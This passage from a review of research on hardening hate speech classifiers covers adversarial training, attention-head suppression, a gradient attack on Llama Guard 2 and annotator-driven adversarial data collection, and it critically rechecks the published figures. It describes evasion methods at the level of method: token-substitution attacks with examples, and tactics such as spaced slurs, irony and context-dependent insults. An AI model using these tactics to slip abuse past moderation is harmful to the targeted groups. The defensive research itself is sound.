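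HABERTOR follows the gradient towards the wrong label. With only two classes, this is the same as moving away from the right label. A term in the training objective rewards larger noise, and a preset range limits its size. The range was 1 to 2 for the Yahoo comments and 1 to 5 for two smaller datasets, one from Twitter and one from Wikipedia.

To measure the noise's effect, the researchers retrained HABERTOR without it in an ablation test. F1 on the Yahoo comments fell from 66.2% to 65.0%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless comments, the share of hateful comments the model missed rose from 25.1% to 25.8%.

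The researchers also compared learned noise with ordinary FGM in five versions of HABERTOR on the Twitter and Wikipedia data. Learned noise raised F1 by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points in all ten comparisons, but AUC hardly changed and fell slightly in half of them.

All these tests used ordinary posts, not attacks. The results support the claim that the noise works as a regulariser, which discourages a model from relying too heavily on details of its training posts. They don't support Tran and colleagues' stronger claim that the noise makes the model more robust.

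### Why rare hateful posts cause trouble

Adversarial training can produce a classifier that rarely labels anything hateful. Zhang, Tian and colleagues compared several training methods in *Semantic Aggregated Adversarial Training Framework for Hate Speech Detection*. They used the Davidson tweets, often called HSOL, and attacked each classifier with white-box word substitutions. The single-step method in the table is similar to FGM but uses only the sign of each number in the gradient.

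| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Recall of hateful posts under attack | Attack success rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.3% | 49.0% | 72.7% | 15 min |
| Single step | 53.4% | 5.2% | 51.7% | 28 min |
| PGD | 62.5% | 8.5% | 35.4% | 158 min |
| Semantic aggregated framework | 87.5% | 77.5% | 15.9% | 158 min |

PGD training raised accuracy under attack and halved the attack success rate. But the classifier caught only 8.5% of the hateful posts under attack, compared with 49.0% after ordinary training, so a moderator would be much worse off with PGD training.

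A common remedy for rare classes is to multiply the loss on each hateful post by a larger weight. Zhang and colleagues argue that this causes overfitting when combined with adversarial training, meaning that the model fits its training posts closely but does worse on new ones. Their argument uses an upper bound on how easily a classifier could fit random labels:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \omega_i^2}}{N}\,(B + L\varepsilon)$$

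Here *N* is the number of training posts and ω*ᵢ* is the weight of each post. *B* is the largest score the classifier can give to an unperturbed post, and *L* is the most the score can change per unit of movement in the vectors. A higher bound allows a larger gap between performance on training posts and new ones.

In a set of 1,000 posts, 80 of them hateful, equal weights make the fraction at the front of the formula 0.032. To give both classes the same total weight, each hateful post needs a weight of 6.25 and each harmless one 0.54, which raises the fraction to 0.058. This makes the whole bound 84% higher, including the part that comes from the perturbation, *Lε*. Intuitively, the model has to classify the worst versions of a few heavily weighted posts correctly, which it can do by memorising those posts.

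An upper bound only limits how bad the gap could get, so this argument shows a risk but doesn't prove that reweighting does harm. The experimental results are mixed. On Latent Hatred, a dataset of implicit hate speech, recall under word-level attacks was 27% after ordinary training and 13% after PGD training. The researchers' adversarial training for unbalanced classes, tested without their framework's aggregation step, reached 19%, which is better than plain PGD but still worse than ordinary training.

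Semantic aggregation changes how the model arranges posts internally. It pushes the average hateful post and the average harmless post further apart, and it pulls the posts within each class closer together. For a simple linear classifier, Zhang and colleagues show that the chance of an error under attack is at most

$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2\sigma^2}{(\gamma-\lVert w\rVert\varepsilon)^2}$$

where *w* is the classifier's weights, σ is the spread within the class and γ is the margin between the class average and the decision boundary. The formula requires γ to be larger than ‖*w*‖ε. If the weights have length 1 and ε is 1, a spread of 1 and a margin of 4 give a limit of 11%. Halving the spread and raising the margin to 5 lowers it to 1.6%.

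Adding aggregation raised recall under word-level attacks from 19% to 60% on Latent Hatred and from 39% to 71% on HateXplain, another hate speech dataset. Recall stayed at 36% on ToxiGen, a collection of statements that the language model GPT-3 generated about 13 minority groups. Plain PGD training hadn't reduced recall on ToxiGen in the first place. The researchers point to ToxiGen's repetitive vocabulary and implicit style of hate as reasons. Its balanced classes may be another, because their theory concerns data in which one class is rare.

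Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on eight datasets and introduced their own method of generating attacks. The framework's advantage on HSOL depends heavily on the attack. The next table compares its recall with the best recall among seven existing classifiers without this training.

| Attack on HSOL | Semantic aggregated framework | Best of seven other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| White-box changes to characters | 71.6% | 17.1% |
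| TextBugger | 34.6% | 27.9% |
| HotFlip | 35.5% | 46.6% |
| TextFooler | 52.6% | 57.4% |
| BAE | 52.8% | 52.7% |

The white-box attack in the first row appears to be the researchers' own. Among the four established programs, the framework was clearly ahead only against TextBugger. Results on other datasets were sometimes better, as on HateXplain, where the framework caught 37% of hateful posts altered by TextBugger and no other classifier caught more than 24%.

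Accuracy on ordinary posts did not drop much. Averaged over different starting conditions, it was 93.2% on HSOL, about a point above the best of the four other classifiers compared. On OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets, it was 82.4%, while the best of the others reached 85.9%.

Some of the published figures must be wrong. In the TextBugger results, all seven comparison classifiers have exactly the same F1 scores on two different datasets, although their precision and recall differ. The framework's average F1 on HSOL under attack is 0.78, which is impossible because its average precision is 0.76 and its average recall is 0.74. The collapse in recall after PGD training is too large for small errors to explain, but an independent group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the framework.

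### FGM against substituted tokens

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tested FGM on texts with real token substitutions. In a version of the paper revised since September 2025, they fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa separately on 50,000 Jigsaw comments and on 50,000 ToxiGen texts. Like Bespalov and colleagues, they describe their Jigsaw comments as Wikipedia text, but the contest they cite used the Civil Comments collection.

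One attack combines projected gradient descent (PGD) with a search for real words. It shifts the word vectors over ten rounds to raise the loss, then replaces them with the nearest valid tokens. In one example, "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" becomes "your terms are consistent with those of most imbeciles", and the classifier changes its label from toxic to non-toxic. In the other direction, changing "USA" to "us" in a harmless sentence about absurdities in the American immigration system makes the classifier label it toxic.

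The researchers attacked 7,400 texts per classifier. The attack succeeded against BERT on 67.9% of the Jigsaw texts and 69.1% of the ToxiGen texts, and against RoBERTa on 32.6% and 60.8%. They report that the attack reduced every classifier's accuracy to nearly zero, but that figure covers only the texts on which the attack succeeded.

They then compared FGM with two other defences: augmentation with attacked texts at a ratio of 3:1, and switching off two of the attention heads, which pass information between tokens. The second needs no retraining. "Attacked accuracy" in the table is measured on texts that fooled the original classifier, and is the share of them that the defended classifier labels correctly. Without a defence, it is at most 0.21%.

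| Classifier and dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, FGM | Clean accuracy, augmentation | Attacked accuracy, FGM | Attacked accuracy, two heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.88% | 94.96% | 88.74% | 42.74% | 65.74% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.45% | 94.89% | 83.56% | 69.01% | 75.08% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.40% | 83.16% | no loss | 34.96% | 23.96% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 85.98% | 86.90% | no loss | 38.67% | 31.98% |

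FGM did not reduce clean accuracy on either dataset. Switching off heads beat FGM on the attacked Jigsaw texts but not on ToxiGen, where augmentation gave the best protection of the three. On Jigsaw, augmentation lowered clean accuracy by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Only 7.9% of the Jigsaw test comments are toxic, so labeling every comment "not toxic" would be 92.1% accurate, more than either augmented classifier.

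The FGM results are also unstable. The table gives the best of ten epochs (passes through the training data), and the researchers seem to have chosen it by its accuracy on the attacked texts themselves. BERT reached 42.7% on the attacked Jigsaw texts after the third epoch, then fell to 10.9% after the fourth and 6.0% after the fifth. RoBERTa fell from 69.0% to 12.4% after one more epoch. Clean accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% throughout, so a developer who tracked only clean accuracy would have missed these drops. Training was much steadier on ToxiGen.

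Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that one dominant attention head in each Jigsaw classifier controls the gradients, so that FGM pushes the model into a brittle state, but they don't test this. The classifier may just have started flagging more comments, which would lower its score if most of the attacked texts were harmless.

### Switching off attention heads

BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in loss, first on ordinary texts and then on attacked ones. A head is "crucial" if switching it off raises the loss on ordinary texts, and "vulnerable" if switching it off lowers the loss on attacked texts.

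In both Jigsaw classifiers, the head ranked most crucial was also ranked most vulnerable. Switching off this head in RoBERTa raised accuracy on the attacked texts by 70.4 points, but lowered clean accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3% on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. The paper's abstract reports a drop of at most 0.6 points, which holds only when toxic comments are as rare as in the original data. The paper also concludes that crucial and vulnerable heads are separate, which contradicts its own Jigsaw results.

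On ToxiGen, the two lists overlapped little. No single head mattered much for ordinary texts, since switching off the most important one lowered accuracy by only about half a point.

### Did the classifiers just flag less?

Most of the attacked Jigsaw texts were harmless comments that the attack had pushed towards "toxic". Only 583 of the 7,400 test comments were toxic, but the attack on BERT succeeded 5,026 times, so at least 88% of the successful attacks were on harmless comments. For RoBERTa, the share was at least 76%.

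A program that always answered "not toxic" would therefore get at least 88% and 76% of these texts right, far above BERT's 42.7% with FGM and also above RoBERTa's 69.0%. A defence can score well on this test by making the classifier less likely to flag any text, which would help people who post abuse.

An experiment by Furniturewala and Zubiaga makes it possible to check this for head suppression. They switched off two heads and varied the share of toxic texts in the test sets from 10% to 90%. The table shows the Jigsaw results in percentage points.

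| Toxic share of test texts | BERT, loss on clean texts | BERT, gain on attacked texts | RoBERTa, loss on clean texts | RoBERTa, gain on attacked texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 66.5 | 1.7 | 87.1 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 51.3 | 10.9 | 67.6 |
| 50% | 9.6 | 36.4 | 19.5 | 48.6 |
| 70% | 14.3 | 22.3 | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| 90% | 18.6 | 7.3 | 36.9 | 9.9 |

Accuracy on a mixed test set is a weighted average of accuracy on its toxic and harmless texts, so these figures should lie on straight lines when plotted against the share of toxic texts, and they nearly do. Extending the lines to an all-toxic test set gives a gain under attack of about zero for both classifiers. Switching off the heads helped the classifiers label harmless comments correctly, but they still missed almost all of the toxic comments that the attack had disguised.

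By the same calculation, turning off two attention heads reduces the share of ordinary toxic comments caught by about 21 percentage points for BERT and 41 for RoBERTa. Their clean accuracy on the natural and balanced test sets implies that both classifiers originally caught roughly 60% of toxic comments, so BERT would then catch about 40% and RoBERTa about 20%.

The researchers conclude that these heads specialise in detecting toxicity, and they attribute the shrinking gain to the shortage of toxic texts among the successful attacks. Both points fit the figures, but they weaken the case for head suppression as a defence on Jigsaw, because switching off a toxicity detector produces fewer false alarms anyway.

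The results on ToxiGen are more encouraging, because the classifiers did catch some disguised toxic statements again. Extending those lines to toxic statements alone gives a gain under attack of about 13 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa, with little effect on clean accuracy.

The class-balance experiment did not include FGM or augmentation, so it is unknown whether FGM's gains on Jigsaw also came from harmless comments. The collapse after the best epoch would fit that explanation. RoBERTa's clean and attacked accuracy were lowest in the same epoch, which would be expected if the model had started to label more harmless comments as toxic. Reporting recall on toxic comments at each epoch would answer the question.

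### Did the researchers rerun the attack?

The paper does not mention a new attack on the retrained classifiers, and its figures suggest that it tested them on the old attack texts. All the FGM scores for BERT on Jigsaw are whole-number shares of 503 texts, which is about a tenth of the 5,026 texts that had fooled the original BERT. For example, 42.74% is 215 out of 503, and 10.93% is 55 out of 503. The other three combinations of model and dataset follow the same pattern, with 242, 512 and 450 texts. A new attack on each retrained model would have produced a different set of successful texts.

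The FGM results are hard to interpret because they come from replaying old attack texts. Si and colleagues' film-review classifiers scored about 45% on such texts when only the random seed was changed. The figure may differ for toxicity classifiers, but it is higher than three of the four FGM scores here. Comparing FGM with an undefended copy trained from a new seed would show how much of the gain came from the defence.

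The tests of head suppression have the same weakness, because an attacker with access to the altered network could compute its gradients and look for substitutions that work with the heads switched off. Furniturewala and Zubiaga did show that the choice of heads was not tied to particular texts. They chose the heads using half of the attacked texts and got nearly the same results for the top head on the other half.

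### Differences between groups

The researchers also found that switching off two heads restored more accuracy on attacked texts about some groups than others. For BERT on Jigsaw, the gain was 100 points for texts about intellectual or learning disabilities, 90 for Hindus and 82 for Buddhists, but 58 for white people and 50 for Black and bisexual people. On ToxiGen, the gain was largest for Native Americans, at 41 points with BERT and 43 with RoBERTa, and smallest for Chinese people and people with disabilities.

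Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret this as evidence that some groups are more exposed to attacks than others. But the figures measure how much the defence restores, not how often the attack succeeds. On Jigsaw, the defence helps almost only with harmless comments, so any group whose attacked comments are more often toxic will show a smaller gain.

Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The ToxiGen analysis used 717 attacked texts for BERT and 674 for RoBERTa, a little over 50 per group on average across 13 groups. With so few texts, a group's result could easily be off by 10 points or more.

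### The same attack on Llama Guard 2

Llama Guard 2 is Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model for labeling text as safe or unsafe. Furniturewala and Zubiaga first tested it on the altered texts that had fooled BERT and RoBERTa. The alterations changed a correct label to a wrong one for only 1.8% to 3.1% of the Jigsaw texts and 8.3% to 14.6% of the ToxiGen texts.

The low Jigsaw figures are weak evidence of robustness, because an attack can't hide toxicity that Llama Guard 2 never detected. The model labelled 90.5% of the original texts correctly but recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic ones, because its safety categories do not cover ordinary rudeness. The old attack texts fooled it 31% to 42% of the time on toxic ToxiGen statements, which are closer to its hate category.

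When the researchers attacked Llama Guard 2 directly, using its own gradients, they reported success on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen statements, or 80.5%. The model had correctly labelled only 69.2% of a separate ToxiGen sample before any attack, so the successes probably include statements it already mislabelled. Even so, the direct attack did far more damage than the replayed texts.

Switching off one of the model's 1,024 attention heads raised accuracy on the attacked statements from 3.3% to 40.6%, and switching off five raised it to 43.5%. The most vulnerable heads were mainly in the first two layers, while those that mattered most for ordinary statements were in the middle of the network. This separation suggests that switching off the vulnerable heads may reduce accuracy on ordinary statements only slightly, but the researchers did not report that accuracy. They also did not vary the share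 of toxic statements for this model, so part of the gain could again come from harmless texts that the model had stopped flagging.

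## How do annotators who try to fool the model improve it?

Human attackers can write new posts instead of altering existing ones, such as an insult that relies on irony or a stereotype and contains no offensive word. In dynamic adversarial data collection, annotators write texts to fool the current model, developers retrain it on those texts, and the annotators then try to fool the new version. The two main experiments on abusive English text both produced classifiers that were harder to fool. Only one had a control group, which makes it easier to tell how much the method itself contributed in that experiment.

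### Crowdworkers against BERT

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, wanted a classifier that could catch abuse written to evade it. They first fine-tuned BERT on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, merging the six toxicity labels into a single "offensive" class. The classifier's F1 for that class was 83.4% on ordinary comments from the same source. They then asked crowdworkers to try to get offensive messages past it.

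1. A worker writes a message that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. Half the time, the task suggests a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to encourage variety.
2. The classifier labels the message immediately. If it answers "safe", the worker earns a point. If not, the worker gets one more try. Workers can earn up to five points, which don't affect their pay.
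3. Once the researchers have 1,000 messages that fooled the classifier, they retrain it on those messages, the Wikipedia comments and the messages from any earlier rounds.
4. In the next round, a message has to fool both the original classifier and the newest one.

The researchers ran three of these rounds. They also collected 3,000 offensive messages under the same instructions but with no classifier to fool. This control was needed to tell whether the adversarial task had helped or whether any 3,000 new messages would have done as well. In both conditions, they added nine harmless messages for every offensive one, taken from conversations in which strangers discuss their interests.

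### What the workers wrote

The language changed considerably when writers had to fool a classifier. Annotators who didn't know which condition a message came from labelled 100 offensive messages from the control and 100 from the first adversarial round.

| Feature of the message | No classifier to beat | First adversarial round |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
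| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

One worker wrote of "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive. Other messages rely on the reader knowing, for example, that many cultures find eating cats offensive. The share of messages attacking a protected group rose from 16% to 25%, while the share that were bullying fell from 60% to 28%.

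The dataset lacks profanity partly because the rules allowed only messages that the classifier labelled safe, and the classifier was good at spotting swear words. But the language kept changing in later rounds. The word "not" appeared in 5.8% of the offensive messages in the first round and 9.8% in the third, compared with 2.8% in the control.

### Did the classifier improve, or did the workers get worse?

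The workers' success rate is the best evidence that retraining helped, because they wrote new messages against each new classifier, making every round an adaptive attack. They also had to fool the original classifier each time, which gave Dinan and colleagues a fixed point of comparison.

| Round | Messages that fooled the original classifier | Messages that fooled the newest classifier |
|---|---|---|
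| 1 | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 19.1% |

The drop in the last column must come mainly from the retraining, because the workers' success against the original classifier rose slightly. If they had become lazier or less inventive, that success would have fallen too.

The next table shows F1 for the offensive class on messages kept out of training. The original classifier scores zero on the adversarial messages because the researchers kept only messages that had fooled it.

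| Test set | Original classifier | Retrained on control messages | Retrained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control messages | 68.1% | 88.0% | 83.7% |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0% | 68.6% | 78.2% |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0% | 31.8% | 62.1% |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0% | 13.7% | 59.9% |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4% | 82.1% | 78.0% |

Training on ordinary offensive messages gave some protection against the first round of attacks but very little against the third. The classifier trained on them caught 8% of the offensive messages from round 3, compared with 50% for the one trained on all three adversarial rounds. Each adversarial test set contains only 100 offensive messages, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance, but this one is much too large for that.

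The 50% is still optimistic, because the workers wrote those messages to fool the classifier from round 2, and the final classifier had trained on other messages from the same round. An earlier version, retrained for one round, caught 70% of the held-out messages from that round. When workers attacked it directly, almost a third of their new messages got through.

Adversarial training also increased false alarms. On the Wikipedia comments, the share of offensive comments caught rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 100 offensive comments in the test set, the original classifier wrongly flagged about 14 harmless ones and the final classifier about 35. Retraining on the control messages raised the number only to 18. The workers wrote only offensive messages, and the harmless examples came from friendly small talk. The training data therefore contained many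 subtle insults but few harmless messages that resembled them, which probably caused the extra false alarms.

### Insults that depend on the conversation

In a final round, workers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it with an offensive reply. In one conversation, a person says they love to read and the worker answers "reading the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only because of what came before.

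Workers found it much easier to fool the classifier with replies that used the context of a conversation. Three rounds of hardening against single messages had not prepared it for this attack. About 78% of the replies fooled the final classifier, up from 19% in the round before, although the workers' average score of 2.89 out of 5 suggests a lower success rate. Context also improved detection. After training on 2,400 such replies, a version of BERT had an F1 of 66.4% when it received the earlier messages as a separate segment, compared with 59.0% when it received only the reply.

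### Trained annotators and four rounds

Vidgen and colleagues applied the method to hate speech, and their annotators also wrote harmless text that the model might mistake for hate. They recruited and trained 20 people instead of using crowdworkers because hate speech is difficult to judge. The annotators worked on Dynabench, a web platform that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues built for this kind of data collection (*Dynabench*, 2021). The platform shows the model's prediction as soon as someone enters a text, and it can highlight the tokens that most influenced that prediction.

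The finished dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, annotators also recorded which group a hateful entry attacked and what type of hate it expressed. The types are derogation (open insults), animosity (implied or subtle abuse), threats, dehumanization (such as calling people cockroaches) and support for hateful people, groups or events.

The instructions changed in every round.

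| Round | What annotators had to do | Entries | Hateful | Animosity, as a share of hateful entries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invent anything that fools the model | 11,157 | 65% | not recorded | not given |
| 2 | Follow prescribed tactics | 9,996 | 50% | 15% | 0.815 |
| 3 | Adapt real hateful content found online | 9,950 | 50% | 24% | 0.55 |
| 4 | Do the same for an assigned target group | 10,152 | 50% | 29% | 0.52 |

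In rounds 2 to 4, half of the entries are contrast edits, which reverse another entry's label.

The tactics in round 2 came from earlier research on what confuses classifiers. Ten were for writing hateful text, such as putting spaces inside a slur, stretching a word with repeated letters, asking a rhetorical question, or hiding an attack in a sentence about what the writer "loves". Twelve were for writing harmless text, such as quoting a hateful remark to condemn it, using "black" as a colour, or complaining about an object ("this cup is totally rubbish").

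In rounds 3 and 4, annotators looked for real hateful material online and had to make at least one substantial change to it before entering it. In the last round, each annotator concentrated on one group, such as Muslims or women, and searched forums for the subtlest attacks on it. They also looked for difficult harmless examples, such as neutral discussions of the group.

### Templates and familiar annotators

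During round 2, some annotators entered many sentences built on one pattern, "[group] are [insult]", changing only the group. They did this partly because a good classifier should protect every group, but it was also an easy way to fool the model more times, since once one such sentence got through, others probably would too. Vidgen and colleagues banned templates after this round because a model quickly learns the pattern and learns little else from it. They also told annotators to write more realistically, since some had produced very odd sentences to fit the tactics.

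The model also learned the habits of individual annotators. It did well on test entries by people whose other entries were in its training data, but its performance dropped substantially when the researchers held some people's work out of training. They therefore rebuilt the test sets so that about half of the entries came from annotators absent from the training data, with one to four such annotators per round. This is a stricter test than a random split, but the other half of the entries still comes from people whose work is in the training data.

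### Checking the labels

An entry can seem to fool the model because the annotator gave it the wrong label, so other people need to check it. In round 1, one other annotator checked each entry. Two experts on online hate reviewed the 1,011 entries that the checkers disputed and threw out 385. From round 2, three to five annotators checked each original entry that had fooled the model, and one checked each contrast edit. The experts then reviewed between 760 and 981 disputed entries per round.

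The agreement scores in the table are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when checkers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The drop from 0.815 to 0.52 is large. Animosity, which people tend to disagree about, became more common in the later rounds, and text modelled on real posts is probably less clear-cut than text written to fit a tactic. Vidgen and colleagues note that a well-known dataset of Wikipedia comments has an alpha of only 0.45. Even so, some of the model's "errors" in rounds 3 and 4 must be entries on which reasonable people differ.

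### How the researchers retrained the model

The target model was RoBERTa each time. The researchers trained the first version, M1, only on the eleven existing datasets. They then added the entries from round 1 for M2, round 2 for M3, and round 3 for M4.

About 8,000 to 9,000 new training entries per round could easily have little effect alongside the 468,928 old ones, so the researchers tried including multiple copies of each new round. Five copies of round 1 and 100 copies of round 2 gave the best results on validation data, so round 2 made up about 60% of M3's training data. For round 3, they tested up to 200 copies, but a single copy worked best. Round 3 therefore made up less than 1% of M4's training data, so it isn't surprising that M3 and M4 perform similarly.

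A model trained on the same rounds as M3 but without the extra copies scored about 2 points lower than M3 on the round 3 test set and 3 points lower on round 4.

### How often did annotators fool the model?

The model error rate halved between the first round and the third, then stopped falling.

| Round | Target model | All entries | Hateful entries | Harmless entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
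| 2 | M2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | M3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | M4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

(These figures come from the paper's table. Its text swaps the hateful and harmless rates for rounds 1 and 4, but only the table fits the number of entries of each kind.)

The improvement between rounds 2 and 3 came entirely from harmless entries. A larger share of hateful entries fooled the model in round 3, partly because annotators wrote more animosity. Across rounds 2 to 4, animosity fooled the models 46.4% of the time. Support for hateful people and groups fooled them 55.4% of the time, but there were only 207 such entries. The rates were lower for open derogation (28.3%), dehumanization (24.8%) and threats (18.2%).

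But the mix of types is only part of the explanation. The error rate for derogation was 28.7% in round 2 and 26.9% in round 4, and the rate for threats stayed at about 18%. By this measure, retraining after round 2 did little to stop annotators from fooling the model with open hatred.

Vidgen and colleagues argue that the error rate understates how much the models improved, because annotators became more skilled and wrote harder entries. This is plausible, but other changes could have lowered the error rate without improving the models. Banning templates removed an easy way to fool the model, and requiring realistic entries ruled out some strange sentences that might have worked.

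Contrast edits complicate matters further. Annotators wrote them without seeing the model's answer, so they were not live attempts to fool it. The paper's overall error rate of 36.6% is what you get by averaging the four rounds with every entry included, which means that contrast edits count in the rates for rounds 2 to 4. Round 1 had none. (*Dynabench* gives a higher overall rate, 43.90%, for what appears to be the same 41,255 entries.)

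Dinan and colleagues kept the original classifier in every round, so they could separate the effect of retraining from changes in the workers. Vidgen and colleagues had no fixed model for comparison. If annotators in round 4 had also tried their entries on M1, its error rate would have measured how much harder those entries had become.

### Scores on the test sets

Vidgen and colleagues also tested every model on entries from every round. The table shows macro F1 out of 100, averaged over five training runs.

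| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 44.84 | 54.42 | 66.07 | 60.91 |
| M2 | 90.17 | 66.05 | 62.89 | 60.87 |
| M3 | 91.37 | 77.14 | 76.97 | 74.83 |
| M4 | 92.01 | 78.02 | 75.89 | 75.97 |

The closest test to an adaptive attack here is scoring each model on the round in which annotators were trying to fool it. That score rises from 44.84 for M1 to 66.05 for M2 and 76.97 for M3, then falls slightly to 75.97 for M4. Again, most of the improvement came by M3.

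*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the four released models and found the same pattern. On test entries from this dataset, macro F1 was 58 for M1, 70 for M2, and 81 for both M3 and M4.

M4 still did well on round 1, and there is no sign over four rounds that retraining made the model forget what it had learned earlier. Forgetting is one of the concerns Kiela and colleagues raise about this method, because if annotators focus on a model's latest weakness, each round could undo earlier gains.

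The first round of retraining helped much less than the next. On the test sets, M2 scored far higher than M1 on round 1, but 3 points lower on round 3 and no better on round 4. On the validation sets, M2 beat M1 by about 8 points on both later rounds. This may be because M2 learned the style of particular annotators more than it learned about hate speech. The validation sets contain only entries by annotators who also appear in the training data, many of whom had probably worked on round 1 as well, whereas half of each test set comes from annotators held out of the training data.

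Duplicate entries may also have inflated the scores above 90 on round 1. *Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), the notes published with the data, reports that round 1 contained duplicates, either because one annotator entered the same text repeatedly or because two people had the same idea. A later version of the dataset removes them, but the published scores come from the version that includes them. If some duplicates were in both the training and test sets, the model was tested on text it had been trained on.

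Round 2 seems to have been the most useful. The researchers also trained RoBERTa on single rounds, without the older datasets.

| Training data | Test on round 1 | Test on round 2 | Test on round 3 | Test on round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only | 92.20 | 62.87 | 47.67 | 52.37 |
| Round 2 only | 80.73 | 76.52 | 77.43 | 74.88 |
| Round 3 only | 72.71 | 78.55 | 74.14 | 73.16 |
| Round 4 only | 72.26 | 76.78 | 77.21 | 69.60 |

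Trained on only about 8,000 entries from round 2, the model nearly matched M4 on rounds 2 and 4 and slightly exceeded it on round 3. The entries that annotators invented freely in round 1 were easy for the model to learn but did little to prepare it for later attacks. It isn't clear what made round 2 better, because the prescribed tactics and the contrast edits both started then.

All four target models used the RoBERTa architecture, so the annotators may have been exploiting weaknesses specific to it. Kiela and colleagues recommend having annotators face several different models at once to reduce this risk, and Vidgen and colleagues planned to try other models in later rounds.

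### HateCheck

Accuracy on Röttger and colleagues' HateCheck suite rose from 60% for M1 to 95% for M4. Perspective, the best system in the original HateCheck tests, reached 77%. Di Bonaventura and colleagues confirmed the trend with the released models, whose macro F1 on HateCheck was 0.62, 0.83, 0.92 and 0.95 from M1 to M4. The models showed no similar improvement on ordinary Reddit posts.

M1 did so poorly on HateCheck that a program calling everything hateful would have beaten it, since 68.8% of the entries are hateful. Some of M2's improvement over M1 may have come from flagging more sentences as hateful. Only 22% of M1's training data was hateful or toxic, while 65% of the entries in round 1 were hateful. M2 caught 91% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck but labelled only 67% of the harmless ones correctly, fewer than M1 did.

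M4's results are more convincing because it scored 95% on hateful sentences and 93% on harmless ones, and a model can't do well on both just by flagging more. Most of the improvement after M2 was on harmless sentences, which the annotators had practised writing from round 2 onwards.

HateCheck is also a less independent test because the tactics in round 2 target many of the weaknesses it measures, and Bertie Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem worked on both projects. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They found only 21 entries that matched a HateCheck sentence, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so the model had hardly memorised the test. But it had trained on similar sentences, and a high score shows only that it lacks the particular weaknesses HateCheck tests for.

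### Would ordinary examples have worked as well?

Vidgen and colleagues did not have a second group of annotators write hateful and harmless entries without trying to fool a model, so 40,000 carefully checked entries of any kind might have improved the classifier by a similar amount. The control in the crowdworker study makes this less likely, but that study was smaller and had only three rounds.

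The longest controlled comparison concerns a different task, in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a passage. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of sentence writing with three groups of crowdworkers. One group wrote without a model, the second tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round about the same ten passages. The researchers then tested the models trained on each group's sentences on about 1,000 sentences that experts had written without a model.

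After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate, but it soon stopped improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against a changing target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. The model trained on attacks against a fixed target fell between the two. Workers fooled the fixed target at about the same rate throughout, but they fooled the changing target less often as the rounds went on.

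A hate speech project that stops after three or four rounds might therefore end before the method shows its benefits. But the number of rounds may matter less than the amount and variety of data. The 20 rounds produced 11,000 sentences per group in total, about as many as Vidgen and colleagues collected in their first round alone, and ten passages offer far less variety than hate speech does. Nobody has run an equally long comparison on abusive text.

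### What the method costs

Annotators need more attempts to fool the model as it improves. In the crowdworker study, 74% of messages in round 1 fooled the classifier, so 1,000 usable messages would take about 1,350 attempts. In round 3, only 18% fooled both classifiers, so 1,000 usable messages would take about 5,500 attempts. For tasks similar to that of Wallace and colleagues, Kiela and colleagues report that one checked example cost about $1.00 in an adversarial dataset, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two ordinary ones.

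Using this method for hate speech takes further money, staff time and computing. Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage, including for training and meetings. Ten people worked for 12 weeks and another ten for the last four weeks. Each had an onboarding session, half a day of training, at least one individual meeting, and a short team meeting every working day. The project also needed a server that could return predictions quickly, and training each model took up to about a day on eight graphics processors.

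The work can also be distressing. Annotators spent months inventing abuse, and in the last two rounds they searched for it online. All of them had seen other people abused online, and 55% had been targets themselves. The researchers followed published guidance on protecting annotators and supervised their visits to hateful sites.

The team was small partly because of this level of training and care, and its size limited whose judgement the model learned from. Of the 20 annotators, 70% identified as white, 20% as Middle Eastern and 10% as having two or more ethnicities. None identified solely as Black, although Black people were the most frequent target in the dataset, with 2,278 entries.

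## Does the annotator method work for emoji and for languages other than English?

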